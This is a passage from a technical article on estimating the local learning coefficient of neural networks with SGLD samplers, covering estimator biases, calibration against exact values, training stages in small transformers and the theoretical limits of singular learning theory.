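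When γ is too small, the chain may escape to a region with lower loss than w*, and the estimate can turn negative. When γ is too large, the pull outweighs the gradient of the loss, so the samples reflect the pull more than the geometry. For problem cases, Lau and colleagues suggest keeping γ between 1 and 10, reducing the step size and running the chain longer.

Choosing the inverse temperature β involves a similar compromise. If β is too small, either the samples spread so far that the behaviour of K near w* no longer determines the average, or the pull toward w* determines it instead. If β is too large, random fluctuations in the data dominate the estimate, because their contribution grows like √β. The theoretical value β = 1/log n gives nβ of about 72,400 for a million observations. Researchers often treat nβ as a single setting and use much smaller values.

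### Why current work uses preconditioning

Some weights in a network have much larger gradients than others. Plain SGLD uses one step size for all of them, so the steepest direction limits the step and the chain barely moves in flatter directions. RMSProp preconditioning divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, and scales the noise to match.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compared five samplers on deep linear networks, where the exact LLC can be calculated. With plain SGLD, many chains diverged at the same step sizes that gave the right average. The RMSProp version was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked LLCs more accurately in the larger networks. Its failures were also easier to spot, because above a certain step size its estimates jumped to orders of magnitude more than d/2, the largest possible value.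 On a small language model, plain SGLD could return inaccurate estimates that looked plausible.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) similarly tuned its sampler on a deep linear network until the estimates matched the known LLC, and also found RMSProp better than plain SGLD. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also uses preconditioned SGLD, with an agent's regret in place of the usual loss.

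### How the pull biases the estimate

Even a perfect sampler would not return the LLC exactly, because the pull changes the distribution. Consider one direction in which K = hw²/2, so that its curvature is h. The pull adds γw²/2 to the exponent, and w then has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/(nβh + γ). Multiplying the average of K by nβ gives this direction's contribution to the estimate:

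½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

The correct contribution is ½. The formula gives nearly ½ when γ is much smaller than nβh, but ¼ when nβh = γ. A quartic direction, K = w⁴, also contributes ¼ when γ is negligible, so a strongly restrained quadratic direction and a degenerate one can give the same estimate. Repeating the estimate with a smaller γ helps to distinguish them, since the quadratic contribution rises towards ½ while the quartic one stays at ¼.

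The size of this bias depends on γ and nβ. With γ = 1 and nβ = 72,400, as in the larger networks that Lau and colleagues tested, a direction's contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.25 only when its curvature is as low as about 0.000014. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) samples around the weights of Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, using γ = 50,000 and nβ = 300. With those settings, the contribution is already down to 0.25 at a curvature of 167, and at a curvature of 1 it is 0.003. The paper uses its samples to estimate susceptibilities, which are related quantities, so the bias does not invalidate its results. But an LLC estimate with the same settings would mostly count the steepest directions. It would also depend on the choice of coordinates, because rescaling a weight changes its curvature but does not change the LLC.

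Finite nβ causes a separate bias when m is greater than 1. For K = u²v², which has the same form as the two-weight model y = abx when the true function is zero, λ is 1/2. Cai calculates that even exact sampling at nβ = 10,000 with γ = 1/4 would give an estimate of 0.430, which is 14 per cent too low.

### Checks against exact values

No theorem guarantees that these chains sample the intended distribution, so the accuracy of the estimates has to be tested empirically. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the usual convergence proofs for SGLD do not apply to deep linear networks. The proofs require a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and with two or more layers the loss is a polynomial of too high a degree to meet it.

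Lau and colleagues ran the largest early test. They generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to 100 million, and simulated 100,000 or a million observations for each network. Some of the smaller classes had 100 networks, while the largest had 54, and some chains diverged. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across the whole range, even when w* was found by training rather than set to a known true parameter. The paper plots the relative errors but does not state them as numbers.

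Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, the smallest LLC over all true parameters, while the sampler started from a random true parameter, whose LLC could be larger. An estimate that matched the formula could therefore still be too low. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead constructed points whose own LLC they could calculate. They tested networks of up to 100 million parameters at the most degenerate points, but the calculation limited them to about 10,000 parameters at more typical points.

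Hitchcock and Hoogland found that in the smaller networks, plain SGLD estimates were accurate at typical points but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones, and larger steps mainly caused more chains to fail. The RMSProp version gave estimates that were systematically too high at typical points, and they have no explanation for this.

A test on nonlinear networks gave much worse results. In August 2026 Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues compared SGLD with the exact coefficients of their two-parameter polynomial networks. They ran five chains of 10,000 steps for each network, with γ = 1 and a step size of 0.00001. For the networks that square each layer's output, they found:

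| Layers | Exact λ | LLC estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 = 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 = 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 = 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

With third and fourth powers, the estimates were also too low, and the sampler returned no number for the largest networks. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues caution that they used one fixed choice of settings, to which SGLD is sensitive, whereas Lau and colleagues tuned their settings for each size class.

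### Why the tests disagree

The fixed settings probably explain much of the error. With a step size of 0.00001, noise alone moves a weight by only about 0.3 over 10,000 steps. In a flat direction with γ = 1, the target distribution has a standard deviation of 1, and a chain needs roughly 200,000 steps to reach it. In the five-layer network, K has no terms of degree below 62, so the loss stays close to zero until the weights are well away from the origin. If a chain has not moved that far, the losses sampled along it are too low. This would make the estimates too low, and more so in deeper networks, which is the pattern in the table. Running longer chains would test this explanation.

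Deep linear networks are also an easier case. Their LLC is always half the codimension of the set of true parameters, that is, half the number of independent directions leading out of it. At a typical true parameter, each direction is either exactly flat or quadratic. The flat directions contribute nothing however far the chain moves along them, and the chain settles relatively quickly along the quadratic ones. In the polynomial networks of the table, the origin is the only true parameter, so half the codimension is 1, but λ is as low as 3/124. Linear networks lack this kind of degeneracy, which lowers λ below half the codimension, and Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that they do not capture all the degeneracy that other models can have.

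Minibatch noise is a less likely cause, because it raises variance estimates, whereas the polynomial estimates were too low. Noise in evaluating the loss adds to the variation along the chain, which can badly distort estimates, especially those based on the variance of the loss. In Cai's test on K = u², it raised the variance estimate from about 0.5 to 6.8. Cai's correction evaluates several minibatches at each point, estimates the noise from how much their losses differ, and subtracts it, which brought the estimate down to 0.58. In the MNIST networks, noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. The correction does not change the chain's path, so it cannot help a chain that has not moved far enough.

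Tuning a sampler on deep linear networks, as *Influence Dynamics* did, therefore checks it only against the easier kind of degeneracy. The newer exact values in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) have the same limitation. That paper derives the LLC of two-layer networks with squared activations, and for typical solutions the LLC is again half the number of directions that change the network's function. The polynomial networks are a harder calibration test, because their exact coefficients reflect directions in which the loss rises much more slowly than a quadratic.

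## What an estimate tells us about a deep network

Nobody knows the exact LLC of a large transformer, so researchers cannot check their estimates against it, but they can check whether the estimate changes when the network does. This is the main use of the LLC in developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. Researchers at Timaeus estimate the LLC at many checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and look for changes in the network's behaviour and internal workings at the same points.

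### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) report the main experiment in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, whose layers consist only of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on in-context linear regression. Each input is a list of number pairs that follow a new linear rule, plus noise, and the network must work out the rule from the earlier pairs to predict the next value.

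For each network, they smoothed the curve of LLC estimates and computed its slope against the logarithm of training time. Plateaus, where the slope is close to zero, mark the boundaries between stages. The idea comes from the Bayesian theory, in which the posterior can jump from one minimum to another with lower loss and a higher coefficient. The positions of the boundaries depend on the smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints and the threshold for a plateau, but once these are fixed, a program can find the boundaries.

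The language model went through five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | What formed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Prediction of the next token from the current one alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position in the text |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, and with them in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000 onwards | Nothing significant found |

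At the end of LM1, the model's loss was within 0.3 nats of the lowest possible for a model that uses only the current token. Deleting its positional information made almost no difference to the loss during LM1 but began to raise it in LM2. The heads that formed in LM3 and LM4 work together. At each token, a previous-token head records the token before it. When a token appears again, an induction head uses these records to find what followed it the first time. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, the model became better at completing later occurrences of the name "Dursley".

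Five training runs with different random seeds all showed LM1 to LM4, but LM5 split into further stages in three of them. Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in the network after drawing the boundaries, which makes a match easier to find. But earlier researchers had already identified the induction circuit, so it was not invented to fit the curve. The evidence is correlational, and the paper leaves establishing a causal link to future work.

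The regression model also went through five stages. It first learned to predict zero whatever the context, up to step 1,000, and then to use the context, up to step 40,000. In the next two stages, which ended at steps 126,000 and 320,000, it became worse at handling unusually large inputs, and many weights in its final normalisation layer shrank to zero. The LLC estimate fell sharply over these two stages, perhaps because the output no longer depended on many of the parameters. The last stage showed no significant change.

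Hoogland and colleagues compared these estimates with the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. These two statistics revealed only one of the four stage boundaries, and they fell from about step 20,000 while the LLC estimate was still rising. Two of the boundaries are clearly visible in the plain loss curve.

The pull towards w* also biases these estimates. For the paper's language model, γ = 100 and nβ is about 22, so a quadratic direction with curvature 4.6 contributes only half of what it should, and a flatter one contributes even less. The estimate can therefore rise because some directions became steeper, even if the LLC stayed the same.

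### Heads, compression and reinforcement learning

In 2025, George Wang and colleagues applied the method to parts of a network. They sampled only the weights of a single attention head and held the other weights fixed. The resulting curves showed heads taking on different roles during training. These restricted coefficients do not add up to the coefficient of the whole network. For example, take the two-weight model y = abx, where the true function is zero. Fixing b at 0 makes K zero for every a, so the restricted coefficient of a is 0. Likewise, fixing a at 0 gives b a restricted coefficient of 0, but the LLC of the pair at the origin is 1/2.

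Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested the estimates on much larger models. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints, in sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. This number rose with the LLC estimate. Within a training run, the relation was nearly linear, with R² of at least 0.98, after they excluded some checkpoints from the fits.

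Part of this correlation may reflect training time. In most of the models both quantities rise steadily during training, and plotting the number of values against the training step gives curves of much the same shape. Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. When weight matrices were replaced with smaller factors, the results mostly followed the expected pattern, although the largest model levelled off late in training. Removing attention heads gave loss curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

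The theoretical link is also looser than the straight-line fits suggest. The paper proves that the leading term in the description length of a distribution, in a certain code, is λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient. For rounding, it gives an informal argument that each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits to keep the rise in loss below ε. At ε = 0.5 this is λ/d, which is at most half a bit. The formula describes how the number of bits grows as ε shrinks and cannot predict the measurements at ε = 0.5. It also makes the logarithm of the number of values each weight can take linear in λ, whereas the fits use the number itself.

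*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free energy formula to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the agent's expected return and the best possible expected return. The theorem requires that no possible episode earn more than the best expected return from its starting point, which rules out most environments where an agent can get lucky.

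The experiment places a mouse and a piece of cheese on a grid, with the cheese most often in the top-left corner. The mouse first moved up or left at random. It then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on a shortest path, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Over 25 training runs, the mean LLC estimates in these three phases were 28, 126 and 329, and regret fell at each transition. The researchers had chosen settings that made two transitions as common as possible. Within the last phase the estimate slowly declined while the policy barely changed, so the estimate reflected something in the weights that was not visible in the behaviour.

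### Do deep networks meet the conditions?

The LLC is a property of the loss function. Its definition requires K to be analytic and w* to be a local minimum. The free energy formula also requires conditions on the data, and it holds only as n grows without limit.

**Analytic K.** K can be analytic for networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh or the GELU function in Pythia. The widely used ReLU function, max(0, x), has a kink at zero, so the theorem does not cover ReLU networks as it stands. There is a partial workaround when the inputs take finitely many values. Weight space then divides into finitely many regions according to which units are active on which inputs, and K is analytic on each region. The volume law holds in each region, and the smallest exponent dominates the total volume. The free energy formula would still need a separate proof.

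**A local minimum.** Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that most checkpoints during training are not local minima. They find it surprising that the estimator works there at all, but report that a strong enough pull towards w* (a large enough γ) gives stable estimates. Stable estimates can still be inaccurate. Where the loss slopes, the estimate is too low, and a larger γ reduces this error but does not give the estimate a meaning. They suggest that sampling may measure the LLC of another function that has a critical point at w*, but nobody has identified such a function.

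**Independent samples.** The theory assumes independent samples, but successive words in a text depend on one another. Urdshals and colleagues call this assumption "a severe theoretical weakness". They treat each block of text as a single observation, which is reasonable for pretraining but does not cover later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The loss used by Hoogland and colleagues has a related problem, because it adds up predictions from overlapping stretches of the same sequence. When they compared this loss with a proper likelihood in the regression model, the checkpoints kept the same order and most of the estimates barely changed. In reinforcement learning, the theorem allows the policy to change between episodes but treats the episodes as independent, whereas in practice each policy depends on earlier episodes.

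Watanabe's theory requires relatively finite variance, which is a weaker condition than the model containing the true distribution. No one expects a language model to contain the exact distribution of human text. Let f be the log-likelihood ratio between the best parameter and a parameter w, for one observation. The average of f² must be at most a constant times the average of f. This fails, for example, if the true mean of a normal distribution is 0 but the model allows only 1 and −1. The two choices are equally good, so f averages zero between them, but f² does not because f varies from one observation to the next. In cases like this, the free energy can contain a term larger than λ log n. The reinforcement learning theorem needs a similar condition at local minima that are not global ones, and none of these papers verifies it for a transformer.

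### Sample size and volume

The formula describes the limit as n tends to infinity, but the estimates use small values of nβ. Hoogland and colleagues chose nβ as if the language model's dataset had 100 examples. For Pythia, Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 with γ = 300 and obtained estimates in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters. At those settings, a quadratic direction with a curvature of 10 adds only half of its true contribution to the estimate, which probably explains much of why the estimates are so low. Urdshals and colleagues regard the gap between estimated and true values as a main limitation. They therefore compare only checkpoints of one model at fixed settings, and assume that the bias does not distort the comparison.

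A small nβ can be appropriate, because the exact exponent may describe a scale too fine to matter. Take K = w⁴ + 0.0001w². Its exact coefficient is 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates close to zero. But it dominates only where K is below about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so a posterior needs roughly 50 million observations before it reflects the exponent 1/2. At nβ = 30 and with a negligible pull, sampling would give about 1/4, which describes the landscape better below that sample size.

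A broader objection is that the volume of low-loss parameters at a realistic loss is what matters, and the limiting exponent is a poor guide to it. Suppose two minima have the same loss and the same λ, but one is ten times more sharply curved in each of 1,000 directions. The sharper minimum's low-loss region is smaller by a factor of 10⁵⁰⁰, which adds about 1,150 to the free energy. At a million observations, a difference of 83 in λ would have about the same effect. The free energy formula puts this term in the remainder, which stays bounded as n grows but can be enormous for a large network. Measuring the volume directly at a chosen loss would include it. The drawback is that rescaling the weights changes the volume but not the exponent. However, rescaling also changes LLC estimates for large networks, because of the pull towards w*.

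### Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference

The most serious objection is that a theorem about where the posterior concentrates does not explain where training ends up. The posterior weighs every region of parameter space by its fit and its volume, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from its starting point and may never reach the region with most of the posterior mass. Hoogland and colleagues call the connection between the two an analogy, and the reinforcement learning paper lists it as an open problem.

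Supporters of the approach have two replies. The first is that the LLC describes the loss landscape near a network's parameters however training reached them, so it can be a useful measurement even if training is nothing like Bayesian inference. This defends the stage curves, but not the claim that the free energy formula explains why networks end up with simple solutions. The second is to treat Bayesian learning as an idealised model and test its predictions. A 2023 study by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found rapid transitions between encodings in small autoencoders under both Bayesian inference and gradient descent, with sudden changes in the LLC estimate. In the grid experiment, regret likewise fell as the estimate rose.

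These tests support the analogy only weakly, because other theories also predict that networks learn simple solutions before complex ones. In deep linear networks, for example, this order follows from the training dynamics without any use of a posterior. The LLC estimate also fell during some stages of the transformer experiments. This is consistent with the formula, since a lower coefficient at the same loss would reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say no theory yet accounts for these stages. A stronger test would use the sample size n at which the posterior should switch between two minima, where n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss.

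Another objection, which would hold even if training were exactly Bayesian, is that the learning coefficient depends on how the model is parametrised. For instance, writing the mean of a normal distribution as μ³ lowers λ only when the true mean is 0, and writing it as 5 + μ³ lowers λ only when the true mean is 5. A preference for small λ helps a network generalise only if the functions with small λ in its architecture also suit real data, which the free energy formula does not establish.

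### What an exact coefficient could reveal

Even if all these problems were solved and we knew λ exactly, it could still miss some of the geometry, as Graziani shows for networks with polynomial activations. In these networks, each choice of weights gives a polynomial function. The functions that a network can compute form a geometric set, which may have singular points of its own. If the network has no redundancy beyond its symmetries, then λ = d/2 at a typical function, where d is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the symmetries.

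Whether λ is lower at a singular point of the set of functions depends on the kind of singularity. For example, the curve (t² − 1, t³ − t) crosses itself at the origin, which it passes through at t = 1 and t = −1. Near either value of t, the squared distance from the origin grows quadratically, so λ is 1/2, as at an ordinary point. The curve (t², t³) has a cusp at the origin, where its velocity is zero. The squared distance is t⁴ + t⁶, so λ is 1/4.

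Graziani proves the same distinction for polynomial networks, excluding functions produced by degenerate weights, such as weights that leave units inactive. If changes in the weights can move the function in d independent directions at every real choice of weights that produces it, then λ = d/2 and m = 1, even where branches of the set cross. If only r < d directions are available at some such choice inside the parameter region, then λ is at most (d + r)/4. For the cusp, d = 1 and r = 0, and the bound gives exactly 1/4. Crossings do not affect the coefficient because it depends on the neighbourhood of one choice of weights at a time, while a crossing involves several choices.

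Murfet and Troiani argue in *Programs as Singularities* (2026) that λ can reflect how a program works. They study Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. In their setup, a universal machine runs each program by reading its code from a tape, and it may misread entries with small probabilities. These probabilities are the parameters, so an ordinary program becomes a single point in a continuous space. If the program is correct, K near that point stays within constant factors of the average squared probability of a wrong output.

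This connects the geometry of K to the effect of errors. If misreading an entry never changes the output, K is flat in that direction. If the program can recover from any single misreading, the output is wrong only when there are at least two, so K has no terms below degree four. With d parameters, λ is then at most d/4, half its value for a regular model. Two programs that compute the same function can therefore have different values of λ, and with enough data the posterior gives more weight to the one with the smaller λ.

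The paper works through a program that checks whether a string contains the letter A, run for two steps on six short inputs. The program has 30 parameters, and misreading a parameter has a first-order effect for only six of them. These six contribute at most 1/2 each to λ and the other 24 at most 1/4 each, so λ is at most 9, whereas a regular model with 30 parameters has λ = 15. Even if we knew that λ was 9, we could not recover the program from that value, because many other programs could share it. Most of the information about the program's structure is in the full expansion of K, which shows which errors matter and which cancel one another.

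These results also depend on the choice of universal machine and on how the noise enters. Murfet and Troiani hypothesize that the geometry encodes internal structure in general, including in neural networks. They also expect lower-order terms in the free energy to matter for programs, and λ does not capture those terms.
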